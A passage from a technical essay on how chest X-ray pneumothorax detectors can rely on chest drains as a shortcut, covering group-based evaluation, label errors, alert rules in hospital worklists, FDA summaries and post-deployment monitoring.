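min over θ of max over *g* of (1/*n*_g) × (sum of the losses in group *g*),

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and *n*_g for the number of images in the group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) states this formula only for nonempty groups, since otherwise it would divide by zero. Balanced sampling needs equal numbers from every group and would have no drained positives to draw. Recalibration by group divides by the prevalence among drained patients, which is also zero.

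*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* includes a training penalty on differences in average score between drained and undrained images with the same label. The program skips the penalty for a label whenever a training batch has no drained images or no undrained images with that label. If the target were untreated pneumothorax, the method would still run, but it would always skip the penalty for positives because none of them would have a drain.

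A developer could delete the empty group and continue with three, but the 100 drained negatives would still combine patients with and without visible air. A perfect detector of visible air flags the 50 who have it, and these count as errors, so its accuracy on the group is 0.50. That looks like guessing, even though every error is in a patient with visible air.

It is better to define the groups by air and drain, whatever the target. The four groups then contain 50, 30, 50 and 870 images, so none is empty. When the target is untreated pneumothorax, images with both air and a drain count as negatives. The air detector scores 0 on that group and 1 on the other three, which shows that its only error is to flag pneumothoraces that already have a drain.

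A group can also be empty because the researchers collected no examples. In *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023) tested how well the Annalise CXR system judged whether tubes were in a satisfactory position. They could not calculate an AUROC for tracheostomy tubes, which enter the windpipe through the neck, because every one in the test set was well placed. More data could fill that group, but not the group of drained patients with an untreated pneumothorax, which is empty by definition.

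### Finer groups for actionable pneumothorax

For actionable pneumothorax, grouping by air and drain is still too coarse, because stable and worsening drained patients have the same air and the same tube. Undrained patients with air also differ in urgency, and size is a rough guide to that. Suppose that 18 of the 30 undrained pneumothoraces in the example are large and 16 of those need action, compared with four of the 12 small ones. Three simple rules, each applied without error, then have these accuracies:

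| Group | Images | Need action | Flag all air | Flag air without a drain | Flag large air without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drained, stable air | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Drained, worsening air | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drained, no air | 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Undrained, large | 18 | 16 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Undrained, small | 12 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Undrained, no air | 870 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
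| All images | 1,000 | 30 | 0.950 | 0.980 | 0.984 |

The rule with the highest overall accuracy flags only large pneumothoraces without a drain, but it misses 14 of the 30 patients who need action. The finer groups show that 10 of those 14 have failing drains.

The small undrained group needs to be split further. When the rule stops flagging small pneumothoraces, accuracy in this group rises from 0.33 to 0.67, but the rule misses all four patients who need action. In a group with both positives and negatives, accuracy can rise because the rule gives everyone the more common answer. Developers should report sensitivity and specificity for each size group, or make "small and needs action" a separate group.

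They also have to decide what counts as small. Li and colleagues cut the SIIM-ACR positives into quarters by mask size, and the average mask in the third quarter covered 1.2% of the image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses three groups of 144 images from the same dataset, and its group with the largest masks starts at 1.2%. The same image can therefore be in the top group in one study and the third quarter in the other. A radiologist's categories, such as the "moderate" and "large" that Taylor and colleagues used, at least don't depend on which other images are in the dataset.

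The worsening group is harder to label, because an annotator has to compare each image with the previous one. *ProME* (2026) notes that group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which would be a lot of work here. Leaving the group out is risky too. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that some group always exists for which group DRO on the other groups either brings no improvement over ordinary training or permits a worse solution. Schema completion, which labels the groups only in the test set, takes less work and can reveal a failure, but it doesn't supply the data to fix it.

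Even a test set needs many images, because the groups are rare. If a system detects eight of the ten worsening cases, a 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 44% to 97%. Detecting 80 of 100 would narrow the interval to 71% to 87%, but at the rate in the example, finding 100 such cases would take 10,000 images.

Small groups also bias the worst-group figure downward. If a model's true accuracy is 0.80 in each of six groups of 25 images, chance alone moves each measured accuracy by about 0.08, and the lowest of the six will be around 0.70 on average. A developer who lists more groups will tend to report a worse minimum for the same model, so the figure needs a confidence interval that allows for the number of groups.

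### Choosing between two models

Suppose a hospital has two detectors of visible pneumothorax, and tests both on the 1,000 images.

| Group | Images | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Expected errors of A | Expected errors of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drained positives | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Undrained positives | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Drained negatives | 50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 20 | 10 |
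| Undrained negatives | 870 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 43.5 | 87 |

Model A looks more reliant on drains, since it does very well on patients with both a drain and a pneumothorax and badly on those with a drain but no pneumothorax. Its worst-group accuracy is 0.60, compared with 0.70 for B. But A is better on both groups without drains, so it misses fewer untreated patients and raises half as many false alarms about people with neither a drain nor a pneumothorax.

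Other ways of summarizing the four accuracies give different answers.

| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all images | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Mean of the four groups | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Harmonic mean of the four groups | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Mean of undrained positives and drained negatives | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Worst group | 0.60 | 0.70 |

As alternatives to worst-group performance, *The Clever Hans Mirage* lists the mean over groups and accuracy on the groups where the usual link between cue and label fails. Kina and Petersen chose their models' settings using the harmonic mean of AUROCs because, unlike worst-group performance, it takes every image into account. It also gives more weight to low values than the ordinary mean does.

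The best argument for judging a model by its worst group is that overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the worst of them. If the accuracies within groups stay the same, B will be right at least 70% of the time in any hospital, however its patients are divided among the groups, while A's accuracy could fall to 60%. On a surgical ward where 60 of 100 patients have a drain and no air, 10 have both, five have air only and 25 have neither, A would make 27 errors and B 18.

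On that ward, B would raise about 11 fewer false alarms and miss about two more pneumothoraces. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each error does, which worst-group accuracy doesn't measure. Even if missed pneumothoraces did no harm, B would be the better choice for the original 1,000 images only if a false alarm about a drained patient did more than four times as much harm as one about an undrained patient. That is possible if false alarms keep drains in for extra days, but someone would have to argue for it.

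Worst-group accuracy treats all groups as equally important, so choosing it is a value judgment. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022), which presents a method for raising worst-group accuracy, cautions against naively taking the results as a "measure of justice".

If the hospital wants to detect untreated pneumothorax, images with both air and a drain become negatives, and accuracy on them drops from 0.95 to 0.05 for A and from 0.80 to 0.20 for B. B still has the higher worst-group accuracy, but now only because it misses the air more often. Neither model suits that target without a separate check for drains.

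### Errors in the drain labels

All these comparisons assume that the drain labels are right. The largest public set of drain labels for ChestX-ray14, NEATX, comes from *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023). Two team members with no medical background labeled 3,709 images, and the team kept the 3,543 on which both were certain. A drain detector trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.90 against a radiologist's labels on held-out images, so the annotators seem to have done well.

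However, NEATX covers only images with a positive pneumothorax label, so it can separate drained from undrained positives but not negatives. Sourget and colleagues filled the gap by training a network on the NEATX labels and running it on the negatives, but they don't report its accuracy on them. Because the network learned to recognize drains only in patients labeled as having a pneumothorax, it may partly rely on signs that accompany a drain in those patients.

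These labels seem to overcount drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* uses them for a test split, where they mark 10,494 of the 22,931 negatives (46%) as having drains. Li and colleagues found drains in 11% of negatives, also using images from ChestX-ray14. In CheXpert, *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) reports drains in 23.0% of male negatives and 14.7% of female negatives. The test split has more seriously ill patients than the training split, with pneumothorax labels on 10.4% of images compared with 3.1%, so its true drain rate may be above 11%, but 46% would still be surprising. One likely cause is that nearly half of the NEATX images show drains, so a network trained on them will predict drains too often.

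Pedersen and colleagues checked five of the images and found three errors. All three images showed a small drain near an upper corner but had the label "no drain". This suspiciously high count suggests the opposite error, so the network may both miss real drains and mark images that have none. Five images are too few to estimate either error rate.

Even a fairly good drain detector wrongly marks many images when drains are rare. Kina and Petersen's detector had an AUROC of 0.84. If its scores are normally distributed with the same spread for images with and without drains, a threshold halfway between the two means gives a sensitivity and specificity of about 76% each. Among 1,000 negatives, 112 of them with drains, it would mark 85 images with drains and 213 without. Only 29% of the marked images would show a drain.

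This would be enough to reverse the choice between A and B. Suppose the drain labels for positives are correct, but those for negatives come from this detector, and the detector's errors are unrelated to those of either model.

| Group as labeled | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Drained positives | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Undrained positives | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| "Drained" negatives | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| "Undrained" negatives | 0.94 | 0.90 |

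Most of the "drained" negatives have no drain, so A's weakness on negatives that do have one barely shows in the group's accuracy. A's worst-group accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and B's stays at 0.70, although neither model has changed. Missed drains distort the results less, because they add only 27 images to a group of about 700.

A radiologist could correct for this without labeling every image, by checking a random sample of the marked and unmarked negatives. The sample could show that about 29% of the marked negatives and 4% of the unmarked ones have drains. Solving two equations then gives the accuracy on images that actually have drains and on those that don't. The correction fails if the same feature causes errors in both networks, such as a monitor lead that the detector marks as a drain and the classifier treats as a sign of pneumothorax. Cheplygina and colleagues recommend non-expert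 labels for training but warn against using them to claim that one algorithm is better than another.

### Finding groups without labels

A computer can also search for groups that nobody has labeled. Olesen and colleagues trained pneumothorax classifiers on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, then compressed each network's internal representation of an image to 128 numbers. They clustered the positive and negative images separately and ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between a score and the correct answer (0 or 1). They selected the extremes by their confidence limits so that small clusters would not come first by chance. They used drain labels only afterward, to interpret the clusters.

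The best and worst clusters differed in how many images showed a drain. As the paper words it, the worst positive clusters had more drains than average, which is puzzling because reliance on drains should produce the reverse. In a clearer, direct comparison, scores were consistently higher on images with a drain, for both sexes, both labels and both datasets.

The search also helped explain an older finding that pneumothorax classifiers perform differently for men and women. On CheXpert, the difference was significant in the ordinary test set but not when Olesen and colleagues made drains equally common in both sexes. A team that grouped patients only by sex would have noticed the gap but might have looked for its cause in anatomy.

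Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, formed their clusters without using diagnostic labels, though they needed the labels to measure accuracy. Their classifier detected enlarged hearts on X-rays from an extended version of CheXpert. Its accuracy was around 90% in most clusters but below 60% in some, and splitting the data by 20 recorded attributes had revealed no groups with accuracy that low. The clusters did not match those attributes well, so the team could show that the classifier did poorly on some patients but could not say what kinds of patients they were.

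*Beyond Metadata* makes this criticism of such methods in general, arguing that they may not show clinicians what failed or why. Its own method predicts named properties, such as age group or image quality, from each image and groups the images by those properties. These groups are easier to understand, but someone has to choose the properties first.

An error-based search also doesn't show how much a group matters. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe a classifier that separated normal from abnormal X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands. Its AUROC was 0.91 overall but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. They considered this gap unlikely to matter to patients, because the disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding. In a set of hip X-rays, sensitivity was 0.98 overall and 0.90 for subtle fractures. That gap is smaller but could matter far more to a patient sent home with a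 broken hip.

The group that most needs attention, stable patients who already have a chest drain, may contain no errors. If the label is visible pneumothorax, a classifier that flags all 40 of these patients is right every time, so a search for poor performance will miss them. The flags count as errors only once someone decides that the system should find patients who need a new clinical step.

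## What each target does in a hospital worklist

A worklist is the queue of images that a radiologist has yet to read. A hospital can use a pneumothorax detector to move urgent images up this queue, to catch findings that radiologists miss, or to monitor patients who already have a drain. An alert about a pneumothorax that already has a drain may be redundant for one of these purposes and useful for another, so each needs its own target.

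### Urgent images, missed findings and drained patients

An X-ray that nobody has marked as urgent can wait hours for a report. When GE applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell Critical Care Suite, its triage software for pneumothorax, it cited average waits of 7.2 to 8.7 hours for images without effective prioritization, according to documents reproduced by Innolitics, a website about medical devices. Taylor and colleagues cite a study of intensive care patients in which a pneumothorax was more likely to progress to tension if doctors had initially missed it. The best target for prioritizing a worklist is actionable pneumothorax, because images are read early in case the patient needs treatment.

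Visible pneumothorax is a better target for a program that marks suspicious areas while a radiologist is reading, because the radiologist can see the drain and decide whether the air matters. A program that checks finished reports needs a narrower target. It should search for visible pneumothorax that the report leaves out, as Graf and colleagues did.

The example of 1,000 invented images assumed that radiologists reported every visible pneumothorax, but Taylor and colleagues cite studies that put radiologists' average sensitivity at 83% to 86%. At 85%, radiologists would miss 12 of the 80 visible pneumothoraces, and a perfect checking program would raise 12 useful alerts. Unless it searched earlier reports too, it would also raise a useless alert for the invented patient's day 3, when the report read only "No change".

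Real programs tend to do worst on small pneumothoraces, which radiologists probably also miss most often. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax on supine chest*, the software found 97.4% of pneumothoraces more than 35 mm wide on CT but only 44.9% of smaller ones.

For patients who already have a drain, the team wants to know whether the pneumothorax is growing or failing to clear despite it. The target is again actionable pneumothorax, but the program needs the previous image as well as the current one. A detector of untreated pneumothorax won't work here because it is designed not to flag patients with drains.

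### Counting the alerts

Suppose that a hospital has perfect detectors of air and drains, and a program that can tell whether the air has grown since the last X-ray. These are the results of three alert rules on the 1,000 images, 30 of which come from patients who need action:

| Rule | Alerts | Actionable | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all visible air | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Flag air only if there is no drain | 30 | 20 | 10 |
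| Flag air if there is no drain or if it has grown | 40 | 30 | 0 |

Silencing every drained patient raises the share of useful alerts from 38% to 67%, but all ten patients with failing drains lose their alerts.

How much this matters depends on what happens to images without an alert. Triage software of this kind usually leaves them in their original place in the worklist. For example, Annalise.ai's software never lowers an image's priority, according to Innolitics (2022). The patients with failing drains would therefore wait their usual turn.

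Suppose that 100 images with the same mix are waiting, and a radiologist reads one every two minutes, starting with the flagged ones. Eight of the patients have visible air, and three of those need action: two without a drain and one whose drain is failing. If the software flags all eight, the radiologist finishes a flagged image after nine minutes on average. If it flags only those without a drain, the two undrained patients who need action wait four minutes on average, five minutes less, but the patient with the failing drain waits about 104 minutes, roughly an hour and a half longer.

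By this arithmetic, extra alerts do little harm. The main argument for silencing them is alert fatigue, in which people who get many unhelpful alerts tend to start ignoring them. Taylor and colleagues favored high specificity for this reason. They argued that it is acceptable for a triage program to miss some cases because a radiologist eventually reads every image, but that a radiologist who has to review dozens of false alarms for each real case may ignore the program altogether.

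The size of this effect determines which rule is better. If radiologists respond promptly to all 30 alerts under the silencing rule, they help 20 patients who need action. Under the rule that flags all air, they would help fewer than 20 only if they ignored more than a third of the 80 alerts. But if only two drains were failing instead of ten, ignoring one alert in ten would make silencing the better rule.

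Suppressing alerts for patients with chest drains would help most in hospitals that have many such patients, though it might also do the most harm there. In the supine X-rays that Rudolph and colleagues used, 1,082 of the 1,476 images with a pneumothorax also showed a chest tube. Excluding those images would cut a perfect detector's alerts by 73%, to 394.

*Clinical Implementation of an Artificial Intelligence Tool in the Detection and Management* (Hunter, Pierce and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which a silencing rule would have suppressed a useful alert. A 61-year-old man with COVID-19 had drains on both sides of his chest. On his tenth day in hospital, Critical Care Suite flagged a routine X-ray, and the radiologist found that both pneumothoraces had grown. Surgeons operated two days later. Hunter and colleagues chose this case and two others from saved images, so it shows that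 such an alert can help but not how often.

Real detectors add false alarms. The table below takes the sensitivity and specificity that Innolitics' *Annalise Enterprise* (2025) reports for Annalise.ai's current triage software and applies them to the 80 invented images with air and the 920 without.

| Alert threshold | Pneumothoraces flagged | Pneumothoraces missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
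| 0.20 | 78 | 2 | 109 |
| 0.30 | 76 | 4 | 54 |
| 0.40 | 73 | 7 | 30 |

Raising the threshold removes many false alarms but has little effect on correct alerts about stable, drained patients. Removing those alerts requires a different target or an additional rule.

### A fixed rule or separate outputs

The rule that flags growing air did best in the example because its program compared the images perfectly. Suppose instead that it detects growth in eight of the ten worsening patients and wrongly reports it in four of the 40 stable ones. The hospital then gets 42 alerts, 28 of them actionable, and misses two patients. That is still much better than silencing alerts for everyone with a drain.

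Comparing images has other weaknesses. A patient who arrives from another hospital may have no earlier image, and the program could then flag any visible air. A patient who lay flat yesterday and sits up today may seem to have more air, because air shows better in an upright patient. Air that stays the same size for days can also require a new plan, so the hospital might add an alert for lungs that have not expanded after, say, four days of drainage.

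A hospital can write such rules only if its software reports the necessary findings separately. Annalise.ai's 2022 triage software lets each hospital choose which findings trigger an alert and how urgent each one is, but it reports only pneumothorax and tension pneumothorax. A hospital could therefore put tension pneumothorax first but could not make a rule about drains. The company's larger system, which Seah and colleagues tested, does detect drains.

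qXR-Detect, a program that marks suspicious areas for a doctor who is reading the X-ray, is closer to a system with separate outputs. It sorts the areas into six categories, which include pleura and hardware, according to a clearance document from the FDA (2026). In a test with 18 readers and 301 images, the program improved a combined score for detecting and locating pleural findings from 0.78 to 0.85. The score for hardware barely changed (0.72 to 0.73).

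These categories are too broad for an automatic rule. "Hardware" presumably covers pacemakers and other devices, so a rule that suppressed pleural findings whenever hardware was present could hide an untreated pneumothorax in a patient with a pacemaker. A doctor looking at the image can tell a pacemaker from a chest drain at once.

### What makers tell regulators

Most pneumothorax triage software reaches the US market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The regulation for this type of software describes its purpose as alerting clinicians to "time sensitive" images, which fits actionable pneumothorax. But in the summaries the FDA publishes of successful applications, companies measure accuracy against radiologists' judgments of whether an image shows a pneumothorax, so they test for visible pneumothorax.

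Under the intended uses, clinicians may not rely on the software alone to make decisions, and its alerts may not point to a particular part of the image. But none of the intended uses excludes patients with drains or distinguishes new pneumothoraces from known ones.

The regulation also requires companies to test enough patients from important subsets, including those defined by "clinically relevant confounders", to estimate performance in each. Chest drains are an obvious example. These are the details that four summaries give about pneumothorax, including one for qXR-PTX-PE, a triage program whose summary the FDA published in 2023:

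| Device | Images with and without pneumothorax | Drains in the test set | Results broken down by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Care Suite (2019) | 376 and 428 | not mentioned | size, view, equipment maker, data source |
| Annalise CXR Triage Pneumothorax (2022) | 413 and 536 | not mentioned, but "clinical confounders" present | tension, alert threshold |
| qXR-PTX-PE (2023) | 201 and 412 | "hardware" present | sex, age |
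| Annalise Enterprise (2025) | not given separately | not mentioned | tension, alert threshold |

None of these summaries gives separate results for patients with and without drains, or states that the company excluded patients with drains. The companies may have given the FDA more detail than the summaries contain.

Innolitics' *ClearRead Xray Pneumothorax* lists 1,138 test cases for another device, of which 1,028 came from the public MIMIC-CXR dataset. If the company published a list of those cases, outside researchers could label the drains and calculate the missing results.

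The overall figures can't fill this gap. The FDA expects an AUROC above 0.95 for this type of device, but a classifier could exceed that and still score every drained image without air above every undrained pneumothorax. If it ranked the 1,000 images perfectly otherwise, only 30 × 50, or 1,500, of the 80 × 920 positive-negative pairs would be in the wrong order, and its AUROC would be 0.98. A radiologist who followed its ranking would see 50 healthy or expanded lungs before the first patient with an untreated pneumothorax.

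### A commercial tool tested on drained patients

A test of Annalise.ai's 2022 software at four hospitals in the Mass General Brigham network did examine drains. Two thoracic radiologists read each X-ray without seeing the original report, and a third read those on which they disagreed. The radiologists also recorded ten other findings, including chest drains. The analysis covered 985 X-rays, 435 of which showed a pneumothorax. Annalise.ai funded the work and employed some of the researchers, so the evaluation was not fully independent.

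The software's specificity was 92.0% overall but below 50% on images with a drain, so it flagged more than half of the patients who had a drain but no visible pneumothorax. Among the 50 such patients in the invented hospital, this would mean at least 25 false alarms, compared with four at the overall specificity. Specificity was also below 50% in patients with air under the skin or in the middle of the chest, which often accompanies a pneumothorax.

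Even so, the AUROC for pneumothorax among patients with drains stayed above 0.90. The software could still rank drained patients with a pneumothorax above most of those without one, but it scored many drained patients without one above the alert threshold. This pattern would be expected if a drain, or something that accompanies it, raised every drained patient's score. The researchers suggest this explanation, and also that the software may have detected signs of a pneumothorax that had since resolved. In either case, a higher threshold for drained patients could remove many of the false alarms, but only if the software or the hospital's records supplied the drain status.

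These false alarms are compatible with the good results that Seah and colleagues reported for an Annalise.ai system in patients without drains.

The test probably used nearly the same images as the company's application to the FDA. Both sets came from four US hospitals, combined consecutive pneumothorax cases with tension cases found by a search, and gave an AUROC of 0.979. If the images were nearly the same, radiologists had recorded the drains in those used for the application, but the public summary mentions only "a range of clinical confounders". The 2025 summary for the company's newer software includes a warning that performance may vary in certain circumstances for three other findings, but no such warning for pneumothorax.

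The radiologists also found fewer pneumothoraces than the original reports had recorded, so some patients had a reported pneumothorax that the radiologists could not see. The researchers attribute this to the radiologists not having the clinical history and CT scans that the reporting doctors may have had.

### Laser scars in diabetic retinopathy

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes can cause to the small blood vessels of the retina, raises a similar problem. In advanced cases, doctors use a laser to burn many small spots into the retina, which slows the growth of abnormal vessels. The burns leave permanent scars that are clearly visible in photographs. A classifier trained to detect "retinopathy" could learn to recognize these scars, just as a pneumothorax classifier can learn to recognize a chest drain.

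In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first autonomous system for diabetic retinopathy, meaning that it gives a result without a specialist looking at the photograph. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to repeat the test in a year. It is intended for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and the FDA advised against using it on patients who have had laser treatment.

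Under this restriction, the targets "retinopathy present" and "retinopathy that nobody knows about" are the same, because any retinopathy the system finds in people without a diagnosis is new. Laser scars should also be very rare in this group, because doctors treat retinopathy only after diagnosing it. The equivalent for pneumothorax would be to run the software only on patients with no drain and no recorded pneumothorax. Every correct alert would then identify a pneumothorax that the ward didn't know about.

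The restriction works only if someone enforces it. A patient at a diabetes clinic may not remember what an eye doctor found years ago, and the camera operator may not have the records. If a patient with treated retinopathy takes the test anyway, a positive result leads to a redundant referral. A negative result is worse because the patient, who should be under a specialist's care, may be told to come back in a year.

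Hospital triage software often runs automatically on every chest X-ray. Before Critical Care Suite looks for a pneumothorax, it already checks that the patient is an adult, the view is frontal and the lungs are fully in the picture. A check for drains could run at the same point. With 95% sensitivity and specificity, though, it would miss five of the 100 drained images and wrongly exclude 45 of the 900 undrained ones, including one or two of the 30 with a pneumothorax. Searching the hospital's records as well would catch some of these errors.

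Restricting the population also doesn't improve the classifier. CheXNet, for example, did poorly on the emergency X-rays from Munich, none of which showed a tube. Unlike a laser scar, a drain can fail within hours, so a hospital that excludes drained patients from one program still needs another way to find those whose pneumothorax is getting worse.

### How treatment changes the meaning of a drain

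An alert can lead to treatment that changes the next X-ray. Hunter and colleagues describe a 23-year-old woman in intensive care whose routine X-ray was flagged by Critical Care Suite. The radiologist confirmed a new pneumothorax, ward staff learned of it within the hour, and doctors inserted a drain. The follow-up X-ray showed the drain and almost no air outside the lung. If this happens often, the hospital will have fewer images of untreated pneumothorax and more images of drains with no remaining pneumothorax.

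Treatment can also change for unrelated reasons, such as the move toward observation in the guideline by Roberts and colleagues. The next table compares the original 1,000 images with two variations. In the first, treatment is faster, so ten of the 20 undrained patients who needed action already have a drain and an expanded lung. In the second, doctors choose observation instead of a drain for 20 of the 40 patients who had a drain and stable air. The alerts come from perfect detectors that raise no alerts for patients with drains.

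| | Original | Faster treatment | More observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of visible air with a drain | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Risk of visible air without a drain | 0.033 | 0.022 | 0.054 |
| Alerts | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Share of alerts that are actionable | 67% | 50% | 40% |
| Actionable cases missed | 10 of 30 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 30 |

If treatment becomes faster, the silencing rule misses half of the remaining patients who need action, up from a third, because there are fewer untreated cases but just as many failing drains. That share keeps rising as the program works better for untreated patients. If doctors observe more patients, the hospital gets 20 extra alerts about patients they have already decided to watch.

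Faster treatment can also make the software look worse than it is. Critical Care Suite detected 96.3% of large pneumothoraces and 75% of small ones in GE's test. If half of a hospital's untreated pneumothoraces are large, the software's overall sensitivity for untreated cases should be about 86%. If alerts lead doctors to drain the large ones sooner, so that only a quarter of untreated cases are large, sensitivity should drop to about 80% with no change in the software.

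Retraining on the new images could make the problem worse. If the labels depend on whether the patient later received a drain, the software's own alerts will have influenced them, and the next version could learn to miss the same cases.

### What to monitor

A hospital should track what share of its X-rays show a drain, overall and among those with a confirmed pneumothorax. If either share changes, the meaning of the classifier's score may change too. The hospital should also record the number of alerts separately for patients with and without a drain, the share in each group that led to a new clinical step, and the time from X-ray to report. A falling share of useful alerts, or slower responses to them, could be an early sign of alert fatigue.

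Radiologists also need to check images without an alert, because reviewing alerts alone can't show what the software missed. Under the silencing rule, 970 of the 1,000 images have no alert, and ten of those come from patients who need action. A random sample of 100 of the 970 would contain about one of the ten. All ten are among the 100 drained images, so a separate sample of 50 drained images would contain about five. The radiologists should judge these images before they see the software's result, which could influence them.

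The software should also record low scores. AI-Rad Companion, a commercial system tested in *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application for the automated*, gives each finding a confidence score from 1 to 10, and its maker has set it to display only findings that score 6 or higher. If the hospital could see the hidden findings, it could check whether untreated pneumothoraces tended to score just below the cutoff.

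Updates can also change a system's behavior. The FDA cleared qXR-Detect with a plan for future changes, which the maker can carry out without a new application. Hospitals therefore need to log the software version with each alert and, after every update, repeat their own tests on X-rays with and without drains.
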